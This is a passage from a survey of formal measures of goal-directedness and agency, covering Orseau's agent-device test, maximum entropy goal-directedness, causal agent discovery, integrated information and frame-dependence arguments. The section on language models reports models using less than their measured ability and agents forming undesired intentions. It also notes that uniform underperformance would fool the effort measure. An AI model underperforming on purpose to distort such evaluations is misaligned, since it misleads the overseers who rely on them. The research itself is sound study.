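The information bounds in the previous section apply to a given goal. Measuring goal-directedness also requires asking how well a goal explains a system's behaviour. According to the philosopher Daniel Dennett, we are justified in ascribing a goal to a system when doing so helps us predict what it will do. If a woman runs towards a stop as a bus approaches, we can assume she wants to catch it and predict that she will wave at the driver, even if we know nothing about her muscles. Dennett calls this the intentional stance. He contrasts it with the physical stance, in which we predict a system's behaviour from its composition and the laws of physics.

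### Agents and devices

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) turns Dennett's idea into a comparison between two hypotheses about a system. The device hypothesis is that the system follows some rule that maps inputs to outputs. The agent hypothesis is that it picks the outputs that best serve some goal in its environment, with occasional mistakes.

Three examples borrowed from Dennett illustrate this approach. Newton's laws directly predict the parabola a thrown stone follows, which a wish to reach the ground doesn't explain, so the stone is a device. A thermostat is a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple. The neural network that proposes moves in the Go program AlphaGo plays well even without looking ahead. Described as a device, it is a huge list of arbitrary-looking numbers, but "it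 wants to win at Go" is a short description that predicts a lot. A system can therefore count as an agent without doing any search.

If both hypotheses start out equally likely, Bayes' rule gives

P(agent | outputs) = P(outputs | agent) / [P(outputs | agent) + P(outputs | device)]

Each hypothesis is a mixture. The agent hypothesis averages over many possible goals, and the device hypothesis averages over many possible rules. Orseau and his co-authors tried this on a marker that moves around a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. A device could respond only to its last move and the kind of cell in front of it, which still allows about 280 trillion rules. An agent took the quickest route to one of the balloons but made errors at an unknown rate.

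The table gives each hypothesis's log loss, which is minus the natural logarithm of the probability it assigned to the marker's moves. A lower loss means a better prediction. The unit is the nat, and 1 bit is 0.69 nats.

| Movement | Cost as device | Cost as agent | Better explained as |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Turning whenever it meets a wall | 20.1 | 45.6 | Device |
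| Straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To a balloon in 66 steps instead of 36 | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| Towards one balloon, then another | 64.5 | 30.3 | Agent |
| 100 random moves | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

The straight path favours the agent hypothesis by odds of about 940 to 1. The slow path favours it even more strongly, because that balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would rarely get there.

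The last two rows show how much the result depends on which hypotheses are compared. The marker that changed goals counts as an agent only because the agent hypothesis allowed for such changes. Without that allowance, its score as an agent was 92.1 (lower is better), and it would have counted as a device. For the random moves, giving all four directions equal probability would have scored 138.6, better than either hypothesis. But the method can only choose between agent and device, so it put the probability of a device at 92%.

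There is a more basic difficulty if any computer program can be a device. A program that plans how to reach a goal is then a device too, so every agent is also a device, and the agent description can be shorter than the device description by at most the length of that planner. Orseau and colleagues consider penalising devices for the computing time they need. But if agents' planning time is not penalised, everything may look like an agent, so they suggest a compensating penalty on goals. They accept that the result depends on the observer's background knowledge and computing power, and they call their definition relative.

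We can make the same comparison in the one-bit worlds. Suppose a device sets A = 1 with some fixed probability for each value of X, while an agent wants either Y = 0 or Y = 1 and errs at some fixed rate. Before any observations, all values of these probabilities and rates are equally likely. After 100 steps, half of them with X = 1, the constant agent in the copy world and the reflex agent in the XOR world each have a 96% probability of being agents, because the agent hypothesis has only one unknown error rate while the device hypothesis has two unknown probabilities. The reflex agent in the drain world is almost certainly a device. It acts the same way as in the XOR world, but a desire for Y = 0 doesn't predict its actions when every action leads to Y = 0.

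The 96% for the constant agent depends on what devices can do. If devices ignore X, "always pick 0" is as good an explanation as "wants Y = 0", and the probability falls to exactly 50%, as with Dennett's thermostat.

### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

In *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, MacDermott, Fox and colleagues drop the device hypothesis. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG), compares predictions based on a goal with random guessing. In their main example, a mouse is in the middle of a grid, with cheese to its left or right with equal probability. The mouse can tell where the cheese is and heads towards it 80% of the time.

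The calculation has four steps.

1. Draw a causal influence diagram. This is a causal graph in which some nodes are labelled as decisions and others as utilities, meaning numbers that the agent may be trying to make large. Here the cheese's position S and the mouse's direction D determine whether the mouse gets the cheese, T. The decision is D, and the utility is +1 with the cheese and −1 without it. These labels are part of the hypothesis under test.
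2. For every average utility that the mouse could achieve, find the most random policy that achieves it. These policies represent mice that want the cheese, with every degree of competence and no other habits.
3. Find the policy in this set that best predicts what the mouse actually does, as measured by the average logarithm of the probability it gives to the mouse's choices.
4. Subtract the score of a prediction that treats all options as equally likely.

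The most random policies in step 2 have a simple form. If u(d, s) is the expected utility of option d in situation s, then

π(d | s) = exp(β · u(d, s)) / Σ exp(β · u(d′, s)), with the sum over all options d′

The number β measures how reliably the policy picks the better option. At β = 0 it chooses at random, and as β grows it approaches perfect play. With n options, the measure is

MEG = max E[log π(D | S) − log(1/n)], over all β

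The best β for this mouse is log 2, which gives a policy that heads for the cheese 80% of the time, wherever the cheese is. The average log-probability of the mouse's actions under this policy is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 = −0.50. Under a coin toss it would be log 0.5 = −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is the difference, 0.19 nats. A mouse that always heads for the cheese has an MEG of 0.69 nats, or 1 bit.

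Because the score is based on the most random policies, it counts only the predictability that comes from the goal. Suppose another mouse always finds the cheese when the cheese is on the left, but only 60% of the time when it is on the right. This mouse's behaviour is more predictable than the first mouse's, but it gets the cheese 80% of the time overall and so scores the same 0.19 nats. Under Biehl and Polani's compressibility test, any regularity would count.

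For a series of decisions, the calculation works backwards from the last one and adjusts β until the model's average utility equals the agent's.

Doubling every utility shouldn't change the score, but it would if β were fixed at 1. For the mouse that always heads for the cheese, the average log-probability would rise from −0.13 to −0.018. For the 80% mouse, it would fall from −0.53 to −0.82, which is worse than predicting by coin toss, because the model would assign too high a probability to the mouse heading for the cheese. MEG avoids this problem by using the best-fitting β, which halves when the utilities double.

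The score is never negative, and its maximum is the sum of log n over all the decisions, where n is the number of options at each decision. An agent that makes ten two-way choices can therefore score up to 10 bits, compared with 1 bit for an agent that makes only one. Scores from problems of different sizes are hard to compare, because a higher score may just mean that the agent had more chances to show a goal.

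A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69 nats, because β can be negative. MacDermott and colleagues defend this by saying that they are measuring how unlikely the agent's performance is to be an accident, and that consistent failure is no more accidental than consistent success. They add that one could make the score negative for any agent that does worse than chance.

### No goal-directedness without influence

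MEG is zero if the agent's decisions have no causal path to the utility. Every policy then has the same expected utility. The most random policy is to choose uniformly at random, so this is the only policy left in step 2. The goal therefore predicts the agent's behaviour no better than guessing does, so the difference in step 4 is zero.

This removes the environment's contribution, so all four agents score 0 in the drain world. The theorem's wording covers only graphs with no path from the decision to the utility, but its proof also works if there is a path that has no effect, such as an arrow from A to Y in the drain world.

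Under MEG, the constant agent scores 1 bit in the copy world, because an agent that wants Y = 0 would always choose A = 0 there. The reflex agent scores 1 bit in the XOR world, where an agent that wants Y = 0 would choose A = X. All other pairings score 0, including the coin agent in the copy world, which scored half a bit on average under Yudkowsky's measure. The two pairings that score 1 bit are the ones in which the agent always reaches the goal because of its own choice of action.

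The score relies on a random-action baseline, which depends on how the actions are listed. Suppose the constant agent's switch has two positions that output 0 and one that outputs 1, and the agent always uses the same one of the two positions that output 0. Predicting from the goal gives that position probability 1/2, and random guessing gives it probability 1/3, so the score falls from 1 bit to log₂ 1.5 ≈ 0.58 bits.

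The constant agent's full score in the copy world is also generous, because MEG compares the goal's predictions only with random guessing. Orseau's method at least includes simple rules, such as "always pick 0", among the alternative explanations.

Influence alone doesn't guarantee a positive MEG. If the agent in the XOR world cannot see X, changing its action still flips Y, but Y = 0 half the time under any policy, so its MEG is zero.

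Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, test the definition with awkward variations on the mouse.

- There is no cheese in the grid. All strategies are then equally good, so wandering at random is indistinguishable from pursuing cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that the definition is too permissive.
- A stone takes the mouse's place. It cannot move, so again no behaviour is better than any other.
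- A black hole takes the cheese's place, and the mouse ends up in it whichever way it goes.

The theorem deals with the first two cases, since both score 0. Rajcic and Søgaard reply that with no cheese, 0 is also the highest possible score, so all behaviours are equally goal-directed, which doesn't mean that none are. That is true, but 0 still means that the goal adds nothing to our predictions, as it does for a mouse that wanders at random past real cheese. MacDermott and colleagues describe MEG as a measure of evidence and warn that an absence of evidence doesn't imply an absence of goals. A hungry mouse in an empty grid may be searching hard, and one could find evidence of this by measuring how much of the grid it covers.

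The black hole example has the same structure as the drain world. If the utility depends only on whether the mouse falls in, the score is 0. If it also depends on the side from which the mouse falls in, a mouse that always goes left scores 0.69 nats for the goal of entering from the left. Rajcic and Søgaard are right that the answer depends on how one describes the outcome, and the theorem doesn't help one choose a description.

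The theorem also has a drawback from Dennett's point of view. A football fan who wears lucky socks to every match wants the team to win, and knowing this helps us predict that the fan will wear them. But the socks have no effect on the match, so the fan's MEG with respect to winning is 0. When we take the intentional stance, we predict behaviour from beliefs as well as desires, whereas when we calculate MEG, we work out what a goal implies from how the environment actually behaves.

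### Goals that nobody has specified

We often don't know which goal to test, but we can take the highest MEG over a class of utility functions, such as all those that depend on a chosen set of variables. For the mouse and the variable T, scale invariance leaves only three utility functions to consider: wanting cheese, wanting to avoid it and not caring.

This version can also find evidence of distant goals early. Suppose someone is saving for a trip next month, and what they do today affects the trip only through tomorrow's bank balance. MacDermott and his co-authors prove that the person's MEG with respect to tomorrow's balance is then at least as high as their MEG with respect to the trip. The proof doesn't apply if what they do today also affects the trip in some other way.

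They tested both versions in CliffWorld, a 4-by-10 grid where an agent has to cross from one top corner to the other without falling off a cliff along the top edge. Wind pushes the agent one square towards the cliff on 30% of moves. They enlarged the goal from one square to four and measured the MEG of an optimal policy, in nats, for each goal size.

| Squares in the goal | MEG for the true reward | MEG with the goal unknown |
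|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37.8 | 34.3 |
| 2 | 21.4 | 32.1 |
| 3 | 16.8 | 33.6 |
| 4 | 18.9 | 35.4 |

A larger goal is easier to reach, so reaching it is weaker evidence of intent, and the score for the true reward mostly falls as the goal grows. When the goal is unknown, the score stays high because the agent always heads for the nearest goal squares, and a narrower goal containing only those squares predicts its behaviour better than the real goal does. In the first row, the search over possible goals found one that scored lower than the true reward, which can happen because the search isn't guaranteed to find the best candidate.

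Small lapses can lower the score greatly. An agent that departed from the optimal policy on a tenth of its moves scored only 2.4 nats for the true reward, though it scored 26.1 with the goal unknown. This is probably because a few slips at the cliff lose so much reward that a far more random policy could earn the same average, which the model in step 3 has to match.

The choice of variables affects the score even more than the agent's skill does. If the variables include the agent's own actions, any deterministic policy gets the maximum score, because we can always suppose that the agent's goal is to do exactly what it does. MacDermott and his co-authors therefore think there is little point in measuring a language model's goal-directedness with respect to the text it writes. Leaving out a variable can be just as misleading. The reflex agent in the copy world scores 0 for any goal that depends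 on Y alone, even if X is an instruction that specifies the desired output and the agent always follows it. When the goal can also depend on X, the agent scores 1 bit for the goal Y = X.

CliffWorld illustrates Rajcic and Søgaard's objection about how finely to specify a goal. A tennis player may want to win, to win by a wide margin or to win quickly. Similarly, the mouse may want this piece of cheese, any cheese or just an end to its hunger. In a grid with one piece of cheese, the mouse's three possible goals predict the same movements and get the same score. The theorem can't rule any of them out, because the mouse can influence all three outcomes.

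Some of these goals would lead to different behaviour in other situations, so one could help distinguish them by swapping the cheese for a different kind or feeding the mouse first. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (Arghal, Chen and colleagues, 2026) notes in its literature review that an observer who can design the agent's environments can in principle identify its goal, though only under strong assumptions such as perfectly optimal behaviour. MEG covers only the situations that the agent actually meets. Two policies that differ only in their first move can therefore have very different scores if that move leads to different parts of the environment.

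### Two mice

In Rajcic and Søgaard's last example, two mice smell the same cheese and watch each other as they decide where to go. Each decision depends on the other, so the causal graph contains a loop, and multiplying probabilities from causes to effects no longer works. If the mice are competing, one that moves away from the cheese could be bluffing or just have a poor sense of smell. Game theory offers ways to solve such problems, but the computation required grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions.

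One could avoid the loop by giving the second mouse a fixed policy and treating it as part of the first mouse's environment. MEG would then be computable, but it would measure how well the first mouse responds to the second one's current habits. The score would no longer apply if the second mouse changed its habits in response. The objection therefore remains unresolved, and it matters for any agent that deals with people.

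Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that goal-directedness cannot be measured objectively, because a score describes the fit between a system and the model chosen for it. They prefer to observe how behaviour unfolds in realistic multi-agent simulations. Orseau et al. already accept much of this conclusion. But the choice of variables doesn't determine the result. Observers who agree on the variables, the environment and the goal will calculate the same MEG, which may well be zero.

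### Language models that could do better

MEG treats an incompetent agent that is trying hard like a competent one that isn't. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate the two by asking how much of its ability a model uses:

Goal-directedness = (actual performance − random performance) / (performance at full ability − random performance)

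Suppose the task is to build a tall tower, random towers average 15 cm, and a model could average 18 cm with its skills. If its towers average 17 cm, it scores 2/3. A less skilled model that could average only 16 cm scores 1 if its towers average 16 cm. In the XOR world, an agent that sees X but always picks the opposite scores −1, so this measure distinguishes avoiding a goal from pursuing it. In the drain world, the formula gives 0/0 for every agent.

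The tests used three, four or five simulated blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. A model could measure a block as often as it liked, but each measurement had a typical error of 10%. There were four tasks:

- Information gathering: build the tallest possible tower from two blocks, after measuring them.
- Cognitive effort: given the heights, divide the blocks into two towers that are as equal as possible.
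- Plan and execute: do the same and then build the towers, while 20% of actions go wrong at random and irrelevant Wikipedia text sometimes appears.
- Combined: do all of this without being told the heights.

To estimate a model's full ability, the researchers tested each skill separately. For information gathering, they asked the model to estimate the height of a single block and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 attempts in which an agent prone to the same errors picked the two blocks that seemed tallest.

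"Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models" tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 runs for each task and number of blocks. Most models did not use their full ability, especially when they had to gather information. Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured five blocks once each, wrote that it should probably measure them again, and then built poor towers. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to full goal-directedness, and their remaining shortfall was within the margin of error.

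Goal-directedness scores differed from task performance. No model did the plan-and-execute task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash did about as well as their skills allowed. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o were almost perfect at building towers as instructed, yet did no better than the others on the full task, so they scored lower. The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, and in a similar order on a separate test of persistence, in which a tower of 15 blocks fell partway through and the model could give up or start again.

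Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers and telling it that its answer didn't matter made them worse, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its estimated ability. The researchers also tested whether long conversations caused this shortfall by leading the Gemini models through the subtasks one at a time in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than when they did the whole task unaided, so conversation length doesn't fully explain the shortfall.

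The measure assumes that models use their full ability when each skill is tested separately. A model that underperformed equally on every task would appear fully goal-directed, because its estimated ability would be too low. A low score can also reflect a competing goal. For example, developers often train models to give short answers, which might lead a model to stop taking measurements early. The tests excluded reasoning models because they kept making up the environment's responses, and the eight models tested are now far weaker than the best ones. The results are stronger evidence that the method can separate effort from skill than evidence about current systems.

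Other studies examine excessive persistence and the choice of goals. *Just Do It!?* (2025) studies "blind goal-directedness" in agents that operate computers. A language model reads each agent's reasoning and actions, then judges whether the agent formed undesired intentions and whether it fully carried them out. The language model is in effect taking the intentional stance toward the agent. In *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (2026), Molinaro, August and colleagues let five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, choose their own goals. People explored gradually and differed from one another, while most of the models either settled on a single solution or performed surprisingly poorly. How hard a model works at an assigned goal therefore doesn't reliably indicate which goals it would choose.

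### Acting on a mistaken map

An agent can pursue a goal sensibly even when its beliefs are false. Arghal and colleagues looked for this in GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight language model from OpenAI, by comparing its moves with what it appeared to believe. The model had to cross grids that were given to it in full as text and ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares. It made the best available move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference.

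A useless object did change the model's behavior. When the model needed a key to open a door, it fetched the key and reached the goal in every run. When the researchers removed the door, it still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. In grids with two equally short routes and a key on one of them, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned to associate keys with progress in games. On a measure such as MEG, these detours would lower the model's score for reaching the goal and raise its score for collecting keys.

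The researchers then trained a small neural network to reconstruct the model's map of the grid from its internal activity. About 70% of the squares in the reconstructions were correct. The reconstructions usually placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but showed the walls only vaguely. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid would have been right on the reconstructed one. The researchers take this as evidence that many of the failures came from a faulty map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

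Some of that 57.9% must be coincidence. In an open grid, two of the four possible moves often bring the model closer to the goal, so even an arbitrary move has a good chance of fitting a slightly wrong map. The figure was 88.4% in grids with few walls and 37.4% in mazes, where usually only one move is right. Overall, the model's moves fitted the real grid slightly better than the reconstructed one, which suggests the reconstruction misses part of what the model uses.

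Rajcic and Søgaard had less success when they looked inside networks. They trained up to 1,000 small networks, each on one of two tasks, and a classifier given only a network's weights did no better than chance at identifying its task. They argue that different networks can realise the same goal in very different ways. Their result is compatible with that of Arghal and her co-authors, who looked for a map of the grid in the changing activity of a single network, not for a goal in its weights.

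A network may not use a map that can be read from its activity. To test whether the model used its map to choose moves, Arghal and her co-authors replaced parts of its activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model was somewhere else. The model's moves changed only when they replaced activity in all layers at once, either at the text of the grid or just before the model gave its answer. Changing a single layer at the positions from which they had read the map had no effect.

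## Is the boundary between agent and environment found or chosen?

The measures in the earlier sections all require a model that already marks the agent and its actions. MEG needs a diagram with the decisions labelled, and Tsiokos had to know beforehand that his agent didn't set the outside schedule. Flint's definition needs no labels, but only because Flint doesn't divide an optimising system into parts. The measures would depend less on the modeller if researchers could find the boundary from evidence, and they have proposed several ways to do so.

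### Agents as systems that would adapt

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues define agents as systems that would change their policy if their actions affected the world differently. A firm that sets a price to maximise profit would pick another price if it learned that its customers had become harder to please. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe would stay the same size if the pipe were wider, so it isn't an agent.

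Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up on the side it chose only 75% of the time. The cheese is on the right 90% of the time. Choosing right therefore gets the cheese with probability 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70, so a mouse that wants cheese chooses right.

The model has three ordinary variables: the mouse's direction, its position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism variable, which specifies how the ordinary variable depends on its causes. The mechanism for direction is the mouse's policy, for position it is how slippery the ice is, and for getting the cheese it is how often the cheese is on each side.

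Researchers can intervene on either kind of variable. Putting the mouse on the left by hand changes its position once and gives it no chance to adapt. Moving the cheese to the left on 90% of trials changes a mechanism, which the mouse can learn about over many trials. Going right would now succeed only 30% of the time, so the mouse switches to going left. It would also switch if the cheese stayed where it was but the ice made the mouse slip 75% of the time.

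The procedure for finding agents has four steps.

1. Take two variables and hold all the others fixed, including the mechanisms. Change one of the two, and if the other responds, draw an arrow to it. Repeat this for every pair. For the mouse, arrows run to the policy from the slipperiness of the ice and from the location of the cheese.
2. For each arrow from one mechanism to another, disconnect the variable at its start from everything further downstream, and check whether the response continues. If the mouse's position no longer affected its chance of cheese, the mouse would stop adapting to the ice, so its position matters only as a means. Nothing lies downstream of getting the cheese, so that arrow passes.
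3. Disconnect the variable at the arrow's end from everything downstream of it, and check whether the response stops. If the mouse's direction no longer affected its position, the mouse would have no reason to adapt to the location of the cheese, so the arrow passes again.
4. Where an arrow passes both tests, label the variable that adapts a decision and the variable it adapts to a utility. The mouse's direction is therefore a decision, and getting the cheese is a utility.

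Kenton and his co-authors prove that the procedure recovers the correct diagram under certain assumptions. Agents must respond optimally to every change in the mechanisms and never switch policies without a reason, and the researchers must be able to set each mechanism to any rule. Each agent must also have its own utility, because the procedure counts a person and a robot that share a utility as one agent. It can also miss an agent whose decision affects its own utility only through another agent's reaction.

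In the one-bit worlds, the mechanism of Y is the rule that produces it from X and A, so drain, copy and XOR are three settings of the same mechanism. The procedure in effect tests whether an agent would behave differently if somebody moved it from one world to another. None of the four agents would, so the procedure classifies none of them as agents, including the constant agent in the copy world and the reflex agent in the XOR world, which both got full marks under MEG. A person who could see X and wanted Y = 0 would pick 0 in the copy world and copy X in the XOR world. This person counts as an agent even in the drain world, where their choices make no difference, because they would act differently in other worlds.

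The modeller still has to decide what to include. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the installed thermostat will keep switching it on whenever the room is cold, so the thermostat alone isn't an agent. But designers who knew about the rewiring would have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat and its design process together are an agent. Kenton and colleagues conclude that simple agents often get much of their goal-directedness from the process that creates them.

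The labels also depend on which variables the modeller includes. Suppose a blueprint determines what kind of thermometer a factory builds, and the thermometer determines whether the readings are correct. Three modellers who included different variables would label this system in three different ways.

| Variables in the model | Decision | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| Blueprint, thermometer, correct readings | Blueprint | Correct readings |
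| Thermometer, correct readings | Thermometer | Correct readings |
| Blueprint, thermometer | Blueprint | Thermometer |

### Growing a boundary from measurements

Krakauer and colleagues look for boundaries using only measurements over time, without experiments. They imagine visitors to another planet who want to identify its living individuals without knowing what form life takes there. On their account, an individual is a group of variables that carries information about itself into the future. Individuality comes in degrees, and one individual can contain others, as an ant colony contains ants.

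Their search starts with a small group of variables and moves others into it one at a time. After each addition, they recalculate the group's autonomy and the new information that flows in from the environment. If autonomy rises and the inflow falls, the added variable probably belongs to the individual. If autonomy stays the same, the variable belongs to the environment.

Autonomy alone would not be enough, because Krakauer and his co-authors show that neither Aₘ nor A* can fall as the group grows. Two alternating agents in separate rooms have an A* of 1 bit each and 2 bits together, even though neither affects the other. The condition on inflow keeps them separate, because each agent's inflow is already zero and combining them cannot reduce it.

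Even with both conditions, the boundary can include too much. Suppose a lamp switches on or off at random at each step, and a flower opens or closes one step later to match. The flower alone has an A* of 0 and an inflow of 1 bit. The flower and lamp together have an A* of 1 bit and no inflow, so the lamp counts as part of the flower. The reflex agent depends on X in the same way, so the search would include X in the agent.

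Krakauer and colleagues don't specify what to measure or over what time scale. An animal hardly changes in a fraction of a second, and nothing of it persists after a thousand years, so neither scale would reveal an individual. They expect to find out which choices work by searching, since the current state of a bad grouping won't predict its future well.

### A boundary that moves with the coupling

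Integrated information theory, which began as a theory of consciousness, offers another criterion. To calculate a system's integrated information, one divides the system in two, replaces the signals between the parts with noise and measures how much the system's behaviour changes. The system's score is the change produced by the least disruptive division. If some division changes nothing, the score is zero and the system is two separate systems. The boundary goes around the set of elements with the highest score.

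Aguilera and Di Paolo's *Integrated Information and Autonomy in the Thermodynamic Limit* (2018) applies a simplified version to networks with infinitely many on/off units, for which averages can replace the individual units. In its simplest model, the agent's units influence each other with strength r, the agent and environment influence each other with strength c, and the environment's units don't influence each other.

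The scores grow without limit near a critical point, where the units begin to align and small changes have the largest effects. Close to this point, the agent's score is proportional to r and the combined score of agent and environment is proportional to c², with the same constant. The critical point lies where r + c² = 2, so the two scores are equal when r and c are both 1. If c is 0.8, r is 1.36 and c² is 0.64, so the agent is the more integrated unit. If c is 1.2, r is 0.56 and c² is 1.44, so the agent and environment together are the more integrated unit.

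In a second model, the agent had separate sensor and motor regions and the environment had its own dynamics. The same shift occurred as the coupling grew, although the agent remained the most integrated unit over a slightly wider range of coupling strengths.

Here the boundary depends on the strength of the coupling, which is a physical quantity, and not on anyone's point of view. But Aguilera and Di Paolo had already divided the units into regions, so they only had to compare a few candidate systems. They also changed the original theory's rule that everything outside the candidate system is treated as random noise. In large networks this rule shifted the critical point, so they let the outside units behave normally. Two observers who agree about the network could therefore draw different boundaries if they use different versions of the measure.

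### The argument that agency depends on a frame

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that no procedure will find the boundary without choices of this kind. They start from the conditions in *Defining Agency* but split normativity in two, which gives four conditions: individuality, being the source of one's actions, having goals (normativity) and adapting behaviour to them (adaptivity). They argue that to check these conditions, an observer needs a boundary, a set of causal variables, a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful and a standard for what counts as adapting. They call these four commitments a reference frame.

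The argument about the source of action goes as follows.

1. An agent must be the source of its own actions. A bird that flaps its wings is the source of the movement, but a wall that falls when a wrecking ball hits it is not.
2. *Discovering Agents* provides a test for roughly this property in a causal model.
3. The result of the test depends entirely on which variables the model contains.
4. The choice of variables is a separate commitment, and the system doesn't dictate it.
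5. Whether a system is the source of its actions therefore depends on a frame, and two plausible frames can disagree about whether there is an agent at all.

The conclusion is broader than the evidence, because one test being relative doesn't show that every possible test is. The thermometer is also weak evidence, since all three models contain a decision and differ only in where it occurs. The thermostat is a better example, because a model of it contains an agent if it includes the designers but not if it covers only the installed device.

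The choice of variables is also constrained. Kenton and colleagues require that researchers know how to measure and set each variable and its mechanism, and that no value of one variable rules out a value of another. These requirements exclude many models, though they permit all three models of the thermometer.

Abel and colleagues make similar arguments for the other conditions. They take an example from the physicist Niels Bohr, in which a stick can count as part of the person who feels their way with it or as part of the surroundings. On normativity, they point out that any behaviour fits some goal, an objection close to Rajcic and Søgaard's. For example, one could say that a rock wants to convince everyone that it is a rock. On adaptivity, the reflex agent adapts if any change in output counts, because its bit changes with X, but it never adapts if only a change of rule counts.

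Abel and his co-authors acknowledge that these arguments are philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of frames and proof to later work. For individuality, however, they can draw on mathematical results.

### The same learner with two boundaries

Jiang (2019), in *On Value Functions and the Agent-Environment Boundary*, studies reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. A program that learns to play a video game often shrinks the screen image before processing it. This step can count as part of the agent or the environment. The program behaves the same either way, but several standard quantities change.

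In a small example, two situations are equally likely, and the only available action earns a reward of 1 in one and 0 in the other. The learner can't tell the situations apart, so it predicts 0.5 each time. If this inability belongs to the agent, the true values are 1 and 0, and the prediction is always wrong. If it belongs to the environment, there is a single situation with a random reward that averages 0.5, and the prediction is correct.

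The difference also affects what theorists can prove. A standard theorem guarantees a learner with unlimited data an average reward of at least 0.5 with one boundary and at least −0.5 with the other. The second guarantee is uninformative, because no reward in the example is below 0.

The optimal policy can change too. Suppose we move the boundary so far inwards that the environment's state includes the seed of the random number generator. Nothing is random any more, so the optimal policy can depend on how every future coin toss will land. Such a policy can be useless to imitate. Jiang describes a task in which a good player should take steps to improve the odds of a final gamble. A player who can foresee the result always wins, so it has no reason to improve the odds, and a learner who copies its earlier moves learns nothing from them.

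Some quantities don't depend on the boundary. The average reward that a fixed policy earns from the usual starting conditions is the same wherever one draws the boundary, because one can measure that average by letting the system run. Jiang also shows that one can restate some guarantees using only such averages.

### Many readings of one behaviour

*Formalising the intentional stance 1* (McGregor, timorl and Virgo, 2024) studies how many goals and beliefs fit a given system. It imagines a theorist who knows how the system would respond to any sequence of inputs, but doesn't know its real environment. The theorist invents an environment in which the system's behaviour would be optimal. This environment takes the system's actions as inputs and returns observations, along with a success signal that the system cannot see. The system's goal is to maximise the probability that success occurs at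 least once.

An invented environment of this kind represents beliefs and a goal together. If the system behaves optimally in it, the theorist may treat the system as believing that it lives there and wanting what counts as success there. For example, the reflex agent behaves as if it believed it was in the XOR world and wanted Y = 0. It also behaves as if it believed that Y is 1 when A matches X and 0 otherwise, and wanted Y = 1.

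*Formalising the intentional stance 2* (McGregor et al., 2025) proves that every system has at least one such reading, though it may be trivial. If success is impossible, for instance, all behaviour is equally good. The paper also proves that a behaviour can be the only optimal one under some reading if and only if it is deterministic. For any deterministic behaviour, one can invent an environment in which the slightest departure from it makes success impossible. A random behaviour can't be the only optimal one, because it is a mixture of deterministic behaviours that would do equally well.

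Readings can also differ in the beliefs they attribute after new evidence. Suppose a stranded sailor fires a flare that a passing ship has probably seen. The sailor's next decision matters only if the ship missed the flare, so a sensible sailor acts as if it did. We can describe the sailor as believing the flare failed, or as thinking it probably worked but seeing no value in being rescued twice. McGregor and colleagues prove that both kinds of description remain valid as evidence comes in, as long as the system's behaviour is optimal among all possible behaviours. If the system's memory is limited, the first kind can stop being valid.

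On this account, no special feature of behaviour distinguishes agents from other systems, since every system is optimal for something. Some readings are still better than others. For example, "It believes it will fail unless it does exactly what it does" fits the behaviour but explains nothing. McGregor and his co-authors say that their framework cannot yet rank readings, and they suspect that considering the limits on a system's memory and reasoning will help. Orseau's comparison of agents with devices does rank them, but only after someone has assigned each hypothesis a prior probability.

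A system's internal workings can rule out some interpretations of it. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (2022) checks whether a system's internal states could encode beliefs about the hidden parts of a given problem, and whether the system acts optimally on those beliefs. The theorist still supplies the problem, including the goal.

### The search for an intrinsic criterion

Some researchers reply that agents have borders whether or not anyone describes them. Albantakis, Massari and colleagues (2020), in *A macro agent and its actions*, use integrated information to look for these borders in a simulated agent. The agent has two sensors, two motors and three hidden units that all influence each other, and it is 97.7% accurate on a block-catching task like those in Juel's study.

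Integrated information is highest for the three hidden units alone. The sensors only send signals to them and the motors only receive signals from them, and any system whose parts are connected in only one direction has zero integrated information. The sensors and motors therefore belong to the environment, although the agent needs them to sense and act.

Albantakis and colleagues also built the same agent out of 72 simple logic gates, 43 of which make up its three hidden units. The 43 gates have an integrated information of only 0.032, less than that of the three units. The researchers conclude that the agent is more autonomous at the larger scale, which would mean that the causal structure also determines the right level of description. In principle, finding the border requires comparing every set of elements at every scale. That was impossible even for 72 gates, so smaller sets or intermediate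 scales might have higher integrated information.

This answers part of the case for frames. If we accept the theory, the border follows from how the elements affect each other, and no observer has to choose it. But it isn't clear that this border is the one we need to measure control. It puts the motors outside the agent, so moving left would be an event in the environment. The reflex agent has no feedback, so it has no border of this kind, even when it controls the XOR world.

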